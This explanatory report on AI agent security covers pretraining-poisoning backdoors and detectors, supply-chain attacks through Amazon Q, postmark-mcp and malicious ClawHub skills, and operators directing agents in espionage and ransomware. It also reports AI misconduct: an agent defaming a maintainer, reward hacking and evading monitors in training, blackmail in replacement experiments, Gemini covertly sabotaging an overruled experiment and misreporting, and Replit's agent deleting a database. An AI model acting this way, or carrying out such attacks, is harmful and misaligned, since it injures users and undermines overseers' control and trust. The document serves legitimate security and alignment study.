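In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the whole path from web text to working agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have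 to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it issued the harmful command at least once. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, succeeded on 13.1% and 2.1%. The rate for a single attempt is lower, but an agent in use may encounter the same trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

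Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a routine piece of software, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed it. With the file path, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% for the prose documents and 3.2% for the sample conversations. This makes the poison harder to filter out, because the more effective documents are also less conspicuous.

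The figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to these agents. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. They also tried 2,500, which contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. At this lower dose, the agent issued the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, so it may understate what a small dose can do. Still, it seems to take much more poisoned data to teach a model a complicated action that persists through later training than to make it produce gibberish.

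Half a million documents is a lot, but an attacker could perhaps publish that many. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to 0.27% of one widely used training collection. The effect of model size is less certain. Success rose with size in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tried, but leading commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

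### What detectors could find in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The scanner tries to reconstruct a trigger without knowing the trigger or the harmful output in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate (the share of clean models wrongly flagged). A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

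The 41 poisoned models had backdoors that always produce the same output. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to detect, because the harmful output differs from program to program. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with this kind of backdoor. None of the models tested had more than 14 billion parameters.

A defender who can recognise when a backdoor fires may not need to know its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to distinguish imminent harmful behaviour from normal behaviour, almost perfectly in test models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar accuracy for models that switch language after a trigger. But the internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the response, so detecting an active backdoor may be easier than repairing the model.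 Some specialised training methods have made backdoors easier to remove, though none guarantees that a model is free of them.

Backdoors also differ in how exactly an input must match the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor, which gives testers more chances to find it by accident. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the search on one model found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the hidden behaviour, so an investigator would have had a useful hint but no proof. Hu and colleagues' agents responded to new file paths almost exactly as often as to those in the poisoned data. How narrow a trigger is probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

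Backdoors are harder to detect in agents because an agent can take a harmful action while giving a normal reply. The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* (2026) make a hidden tool call and give the user the same reply as usual, so a tester who reads only the replies will miss it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), triggers include the user's location, network address and language, so a tester in Paris would not set off a backdoor triggered only by users in Reykjavik.

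In all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. With tools and add-ons, there are real attacks to examine.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code. Its code is public, and outsiders can propose changes. A hacker proposed one on 13 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, traces the breach to an access token with excessive permissions. According to a second AWS bulletin (2025), a flaw in Amazon's automated build service exposed the token, and the hacker used it to write directly to the repository.

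The added code would start Amazon's agent with a prompt to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). Amazon included this code in the extension's official version 1.84.0, released on 17 July. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that figure covers every version since its launch, so probably far fewer people had 1.84.0.

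AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running, and that no customer's systems had changed. 404 Media broke the story on 23 July in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", and also claimed to have made the code defective on purpose. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, the hacker said the same access would have been enough to run real deletion commands or steal information.

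AWS credited security researchers with alerting it to the problem. It first said only that somebody had "attempted" an unapproved change, but later confirmed in an updated bulletin that customers had received the malicious code. McLaughlin, a technology journalist, suggested that Amazon had failed the hacker's test if the aim was to see whether the company would admit what had happened.

If the code had worked, Amazon Q would have been a compromised agent and close to a rogue one, because the prompt set a goal and left the agent to work out the deletions. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario list the case under tool misuse. That category describes what the agent would have done, but the weakness that needed fixing was in Amazon's build process.

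### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark is a service that sends emails for other companies' software. It had published an official tool server on GitHub so that agents could use the service. Another developer copied the code and published it under the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of software packages. Postmark says it was not involved and had never put its server on npm.

Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's server. These emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The agent had no sign that anything was wrong, because the tool sent each message as requested and reported success.

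Koi, a security company, discovered the change when its monitoring software flagged the new version. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. It admitted that this was guesswork, and the estimate seems too high because The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) counts 1,643 downloads in total, including those of the 15 harmless versions.

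The dates also weaken Koi's account of trust built up over months. According to The Hacker News, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the hostile version on 17 September. Koi made its discovery public on 25 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, followed the next day. The package was harmless for only two days before the hostile version appeared, about eight days before Koi's announcement. Fifteen earlier versions made it look established, but a careful user would have seen from the upload dates that it was new.

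The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept copying emails. The model made no choice that led to the theft, so this was spyware in a tool rather than rogue behaviour.

### OpenClaw's skill registry, early 2026

The open-source agent program OpenClaw gains new abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions that may include code. Users and their agents can download them from a public registry called ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the registry, which found 341 (12%) to be malicious. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to 1 February. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%.

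The attackers mostly registered as developers and uploaded new skills in bulk rather than altering existing ones. They disguised the skills as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers, automatic updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own software. At least 335 of the first 341 malicious skills belonged to a single campaign. Their instructions listed another program as a requirement, but that program was malware that stole passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. One of the remaining skills, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

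Koi counted listings, so its figures don't show how many people installed the skills. Koi says the audit began when an OpenClaw agent belonging to one of its researchers, Oren Yomtov, raised a concern about the skills it was installing. Yomtov checked all the findings, but Koi published them in the agent's voice, which makes it hard to tell how much of the story is marketing.

ClawHub then added automatic scanning, but between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two worked mainly by directing the agent. One of them, letssendit, got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. This is closer to rogue behaviour than password theft is, because the harm depends on what the agents do. Palo Alto Networks sells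 protection against such skills, but OpenClaw accepted the findings and removed all five.

### Why approval at installation is not enough

People who approve a tool judge only what it contains that day. Anyone who approved postmark-mcp on 16 September approved a tool that worked as described, but the next update turned it into spyware. Amazon Q's users had more reason to trust their update, because it came from the real supplier.

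Software can also behave differently without an update. Another skill that Unit 42 found, money-radar, offered financial advice. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website, and it recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time without changing the approved skill's files, so scanning them again would have found nothing new.

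Sometimes the user never approves the component that causes harm. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Amazon Q acted on configuration files inside a programming project without asking the user. Opening a malicious project could run an attacker's commands, even though the user had approved only Amazon Q. AWS released a fix on 12 May. Withdrawing approval may not help much either, because some OpenClaw skills set up scheduled tasks that kept the attacker's connection open after the user had removed the skill.

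### What signatures, pinned versions and inventories prove

A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the file is harmless. A signature on Amazon Q 1.84.0 would have been valid, because the hostile code was already in the repository when Amazon built the release. A signature on postmark-mcp would have correctly shown that the package came from its developer, but a user would still have had to notice that the developer wasn't Postmark.

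npm has planned stricter login checks and a "trusted publisher" scheme, but as Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) observes, these don't stop people from installing an impostor's package. Impostors have continued to appear. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a package posing as an official database tool server, which sent out information about the user's computer as soon as it was installed. The right name is no guarantee either. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of a tool server under the name of Postman, an unrelated software company, in that company's own section of npm.

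Pinning means making a system use one exact version and refuse updates. Developers often add a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have avoided the added line, but if it had pinned 1.0.16, the theft would have continued. Pinning also delays security fixes, and it could not have stopped the advice that money-radar fetched from outside from changing. It is most useful when somebody examines each new version before adopting it.

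An inventory lists the components in use, with their versions and sources. It detects nothing by itself, but when a warning such as Koi's appears, a company can use the inventory to find out within minutes whether it has the bad version and which credentials to replace. Koi found that tool servers often don't appear in inventories, because developers install them without telling the security team.

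These checks are weaker still for models. A signature and a hash can show that a company is running the same weights it tested, but a backdoored model may have passed the tests. An inventory can list the model but not which of its billions of training tokens came from an attacker. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, but they concede that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned data. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, because even a perfectly hidden trigger has to produce a command that somebody can inspect.

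## Agents that their operators set up to do harm

An operator who wants to do harm can set up an agent for the purpose, often with the same software that honest operators use. Such an operator doesn't have to work through somebody else's system, as attackers do when they hijack an office agent or tamper with its tools.

### What an operator can set

It takes little to set up an agent to do harm. One example is OpenClaw, the open-source program whose skill registry attackers flooded in early 2026. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as a collection of prompts, a connector that links the model to services such as email and Slack, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. The prompts are in seven text files that anyone who can write plain English can edit. The files cover such things as the agent's identity, tools, long-term memory and "soul", or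 character.

An operator configures an agent by giving it a goal and a persona (the role and character the model plays). The operator also chooses the agent's tools and credentials, how long it runs, and which actions need a person's approval.

Suppose a fraudster uses an agent to send false invoices. At first the fraudster picks a company, reads the agent's draft and presses send, and so makes every harmful decision. A month later the fraudster supplies a list of 500 companies and approves the invoices in batches. Eventually the fraudster gives the agent a bank account number and a standing instruction to bring in money, sets it to run on a timer and checks the balance once a week. The agent then chooses whom to defraud, what to claim and when to give up.

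The model and the tools have not changed, but a broader goal, a longer running time and less supervision have turned a directed tool into a malicious agent. It is rogue towards the companies it bills, although it has never disobeyed the fraudster. The harm an agent can do between one human decision and the next is a better measure of this change than the number of steps it performs, because even a closely supervised agent may perform thousands.

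### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case near the directed end of this scale is an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

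The group built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude, which used ordinary security-testing tools through MCP servers. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting weaknesses, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and what data to take. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis by Anthropic staff, adds that a person directed the final download of data to the attackers' machine.

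These decisions took little time. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and human review took five to twenty minutes. The person's work took at most about 14% of the combined time in either example. But this figure doesn't measure the person's share of the decisions, because someone who approves an action after a short review has still decided on it.

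That is why the campaign counts as misuse under the test of whose authority an action exceeds and who decides on it. The victims had authorised none of it, but people selected each victim and approved each serious escalation, while Claude worked out the steps in between. The false story about security testing may have affected what Claude would do, but the campaign is still misuse because the people who approved the break-ins knew their purpose.

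### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Several security experts doubted how much the case proved. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses, that other companies can use to recognise an attack. Beaumont also thought the techniques were standard and that existing products already detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

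Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, objected that outsiders could not tell how often people had to intervene, where the model had made things up, or which tasks ordinary software could have done as quickly. This criticism matters more for judging the agent's independence. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the pace and volume of requests, and nobody outside the company has been able to recalculate it.

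Some of the evidence for close human involvement comes from Anthropic. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people had to do. He also described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The logged activity was mostly between nine and six, with none at weekends. Klein offered these hours as a clue to who the attackers were, but they also suggest that the campaign stopped when its supervisors stopped work.

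Claude also often exaggerated its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why a state group would use an American company's model when detection was likely, and suggested that the group had wanted to be seen. That is speculation, but if she is right, the campaign is poor evidence of how attackers behave when they try to avoid detection.

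### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes an agent that ran largely unattended. In February 2026 the OpenClaw agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human contributor who can demonstrate an understanding of new code. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to practice on.

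The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It invented some of the details. It published a second post about fighting "gatekeeping", and later an apology. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

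Shambaugh published the agent's soul file as the operator supplied it. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to hold strong opinions, push back against humans who try to intimidate it, and support free speech. Its "only real rule" is a crude instruction not to behave obnoxiously or leak private information. The file contains no instruction to attack people and none of the elaborate wording of a typical jailbreak. The isolated machine protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, because the agent had permission to publish.

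The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator supervised the agent day to day with messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on its work, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", then left it running for six days. Read literally, one clause of the operator's statement is an admission of telling the agent what to say, but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

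### Who was responsible

Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent. Some evidence suggests that the agent acted on its own. The original proposal, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's statement also has spelling mistakes and a different style from those posts. But the operator is anonymous and could have sent instructions at any time during those 59 hours. The public can see only what the agent did on GitHub, and the statement and the soul file could both be invented.

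Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote the description of its character. OpenClaw's standard soul file includes an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, while others read like a model's writing. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent added others, and the operator found the uproar too interesting to stop.

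On that account, the agent was rogue, but it wasn't built to do harm. It had authority to repair software and report on its work, and it attacked someone instead. If the operator ordered the post, then the agent was misused. Shambaugh considers the difference unimportant to the rest of the world, since easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. That's true for the next victim, but the two cases need different remedies. A rule requiring a person to approve any post about a named individual would probably have stopped a careless operator's agent, but a hostile operator would have approved the post.

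The uncertainty about authorship doesn't excuse the operator, who decided that the agent should answer critics without asking first and kept it running after it had harmed someone. Shambaugh notes that whoever deploys an agent is in principle responsible for what it does, but nobody could identify this operator, and no company could switch the agent off because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers.

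### False identities in open systems

Rathbun was open about being an AI agent, but a malicious agent may gain more by hiding what it is. This is especially true in an open multi-agent system, where strangers' agents can join, trade and delegate work to one another. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) surveys the threats in such systems. It draws mostly on laboratory experiments and older computer networks, so it is better evidence of which threats are possible than of how common they are.

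An agent that registers under a false identity is trusted as if it were the party it impersonates. If it joins as the agent of a company's accountants, the company's office agent may send it payroll files without receiving any hostile instruction. A false identity also misdirects blame, and Schroeder de Witt warns that weak authentication allows "false-flag operations", in which an attack appears to come from an innocent party.

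An agent that uses its own name can still misdescribe its abilities. In many open systems, agents choose partners from published descriptions. An agent that falsely offers expert legal translation will receive confidential contracts, and it can alter the translations it returns. Agents can also pose as honest contributors to a shared project and take the benefits without doing their part, as Schroeder de Witt describes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a similar deception by a criminal group, which sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials.

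In a Sybil attack, one operator controls many identities and can use them to defeat rules that depend on each participant being separate. If nine honest agents vote on whether to admit a supplier, ten false ones can outvote them. If ten honest customers give an agent an average of two stars out of five, 40 false customers giving five stars each can raise its average to 4.4. An operator can also get around limits on each agent. If a service shows each agent only 20 records a day, 500 identities can collect 10,000 in that time.

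These attacks take little effort on platforms where registering is easy. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, required only an unverified account on X, according to Shambaugh. He also cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there. Stricter checks help only if attackers can't automate them too. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated had built software that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, completed the identity checks automatically and stored the accounts for later use. Proof of identity for agents therefore has to require money or effort from an attacker each time.

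### State and criminal use in 2026

By 2026, attackers were leaving agents to work alone for much longer than in the 2025 campaign. Anthropic reported that it had disrupted several such operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | What agents did with little supervision | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia, more than 20 organisations targeted | Checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt it until they did not | Set targets and refined the agents' instructions |
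| Chinese-speaking espionage group, about 50 organisations targeted | Searched for new software flaws while the owners were away; 13 agents collected public documents on a schedule | Developed the system, used its results and took part in break-ins |
| Russian-speaking criminal group, about 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Looked for weaknesses in live web applications and exploited them | Set targets and sought payment for stolen data |
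| Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set general goals and used the access for theft |

Mistakes in much of the unattended work did the attacker little harm. An agent can rebuild malware fifty times in private, and the 13 collecting agents gathered material that anyone could read. The Russian-speaking criminals went further by letting their agents attack working systems without anyone checking each attempt. People still generally set the targets and reviewed what their agents had stolen.

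These are also cases that Anthropic selected because they were notable. Guru and colleagues give a better idea of ordinary misuse by analyzing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had broken into. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. The accounts were also not a random sample, since the team chose those with enough detail to classify.

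*Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) covers an attack that the security company Sysdig announced in July as the first ransomware campaign run by an AI agent on its own. Ransomware is software that locks up a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for its return. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and said that no human had directly steered the attack, according to *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (The News International, 2026). The agent entered through a known flaw in a program for building AI applications, reached a database server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote a ransom note. When a login failed, it fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

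Within days Sysdig's Michael Clark gave a fuller account, which *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) summarises in Ukrainian. A person had set up and directed the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. Somebody had also stolen the database credentials in an earlier break-in and given them to the operation. Clark's account doesn't contradict the claim that an agent carried out the technical work. JadePuffer was a malicious agent that chose its own methods, but the human involvement makes "fully autonomous" misleading.

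Another possible case appeared in September. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an attack on a Spanish company that was still under investigation. After JadePuffer, it would be wise to wait for the investigation's findings before accepting that the attack was autonomous.

### OpenAI's warning about groups of agents

OpenAI has warned that attackers will adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives", groups of agents that share discoveries and build on one another's progress. It calls attacks by these groups a "credible near-term threat" to large organisations. OpenAI issued the warning because its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and it expects attacks by these groups to be more sophisticated than that break-in.

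That intrusion is strong evidence that such groups can work. It is weaker evidence about what criminals can do now, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion and the usual safeguards were switched off. In the cases it disrupted up to August, Anthropic found attackers using less capable models, and no malicious cyber operations using its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos.

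Some parts of OpenAI's forecast have already come true. The Chinese-speaking group ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. The group also stored target lists and stolen credentials so that later sessions could continue an attack. Publicly available programs now reproduce much of the framework that the 2025 espionage group had to build for itself, so attackers can skip what Klein called the hardest part. Attackers also spend less on computing by stealing other companies' AI credentials and running their agents on those accounts.

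No group of agents in the state and criminal cases described here both chose its own victims and carried out the attack without human direction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did both, but nobody had set them up to attack it. The lack of such a state or criminal case is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. The companies that publish reports of attacks by AI agents also have reasons to stress the danger, because Sysdig sells security and OpenAI recommends more use of AI for defence.

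Attackers may not want their agents to be fully independent. In Anthropic's database example, the agent worked for at least two hours and the human review took at most twenty minutes. At that rate, one person could supervise six such thefts at once and still decide what to steal from each victim. The warning is therefore most convincing about speed and scale, which attackers can gain without giving up control. A company under attack would have to respond about as quickly whether or not a person was supervising the agent.

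## Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

An agent can cause harm even when nobody has tampered with it and its operator wants nothing improper. In the earlier example of the office email agent, a manager wanted an answer from an outside accountant by five o'clock, and the agent sent the accountant the payroll to get one. The manager had stated the goal but not its limits, which a human assistant would probably have known. The agent then met an obstacle, because the accountant could not answer without the payroll. It was able to open the salary files because it had more access than chasing an accountant normally requires. Training may also have rewarded its model for getting past obstacles, which would make it less likely to stop and report that it was stuck.

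Removing one of these causes may be enough to prevent the harm. An agent that can't open the payroll has to ask somebody for it, however it was trained. Investigators can usually find a vague instruction or an unnecessary access right in the record, but the effects of training are harder to trace because they are spread through the model's weights.

### How training can reward crossing a line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want. If a coding task counts as solved when a set of tests passes, the model can get full marks by fixing the code or by altering the tests. Altering the tests is reward hacking, because the developers wanted the code fixed. Since both methods get the same score,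 training makes the model more likely to repeat whichever one it used.

Many training methods compare an attempt's score, R, with the average score for the same task, R̄. The adjustment is then roughly proportional to

R − R̄

Suppose a faulty task has no honest solution, and the model cheats in one attempt out of 100. The cheating attempt scores 1 and the other 99 score 0, so the average is 0.01. Training weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so it reinforces the cheating attempt with a weight of 0.99 and discourages each honest one with a weight of 0.01. The model then cheats a little more often in the next round. Training doesn't correct this, because an attempt that correctly reports the task as impossible also scores 0.

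*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes faulty tasks in Anthropic's own training. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken instructions. Some flawed tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

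Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments it knew were open to cheating, to find out what a model learns from such tasks. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, including those of outside companies. It also tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

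The comparison is good evidence that reward hacking can spread from a narrow trick to a general willingness to do harm to complete a task. It doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's behaviour comes from reward hacking, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, provides some support from outside the company. It followed up a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat at coding went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, and it reported some of the same effect without Anthropic's training systems.

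### Intent and error

An agent that oversteps may have misread its instructions or its surroundings, or it may have understood both and gone ahead anyway. Clearer instructions can fix a misreading but do little to stop an agent that already understood them. To tell these cases apart, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved when the researchers changed the situation.

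Changing the situation is especially useful because it tests what caused the harm. If a false belief caused it, correcting the belief should prevent it. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because it may not match the process that produced the action. "Intent" here means only that a model's output took account of a limit and exceeded it.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published a set of experiments called "Agentic Misalignment". The researchers gave models control of an email account in a simulated company, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). Willison writes in *Agentic Misalignment* that the emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced, object to it, or threaten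 to reveal the affair.

Anthropic tested 16 models, including some from other developers. Its own Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage (leaking an employer's secrets) and a person's death. Anthropic later tied the 96% figure to blackmail by Opus 4, so it is not a rate for leaking data, although The Jerusalem Post applies it to "blackmail and other insider-style misconduct". Misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted, and models frequently disobeyed explicit instructions.

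Critics can fairly object that the scenario was contrived, because the researchers put the threat, the secret and the means of using it in one inbox. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, gave little weight to staged demonstrations when it assessed AI companies in 2026 (*Progress Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's own staff later found some support for the objection. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers blamed the misbehavior on gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They did not think faulty rewards had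 caused the blackmail, so reward hacking can't explain every case of an agent exceeding its instructions.

If the model was following a story, the 96% figure is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary offices. The behaviour could still cause harm, because a real agent can also act out a story, and some real inboxes contain threats of dismissal and evidence of affairs.

### How later models behave

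According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail completely on this test. A perfect score is less reassuring if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues say no other production model had this training, which makes later models' scores more meaningful. However, newer models' training data may include descriptions of the experiment, since Anthropic published it before they were trained.

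The quality of the training examples mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining similar temptations, its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the AI's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training it on conversations in which the AI advised a person on an ethical dilemma worked equally well with much less text, even though these conversations did not resemble the tests.

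Models still fail in new scenarios. Lynch and colleagues designed one in which an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and the project's leader overrules the agent. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported a normal result. It wrote in its reasoning that openly cancelling the job would alert the team, and it admitted the change only when the leader asked specific questions. It is hard to call this an error, because the model understood the instruction, could have refused openly, and chose a method that would be difficult to notice.

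Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and ten other models never interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs. Many of those ten did override the team openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to some of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, but it sabotaged the experiment about as often when it did not mention this.

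### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Deployed agents overstep their instructions in less dramatic ways. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a program with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By the eighth day Lemkin was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", Tom's Hardware reported. On the ninth, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes.

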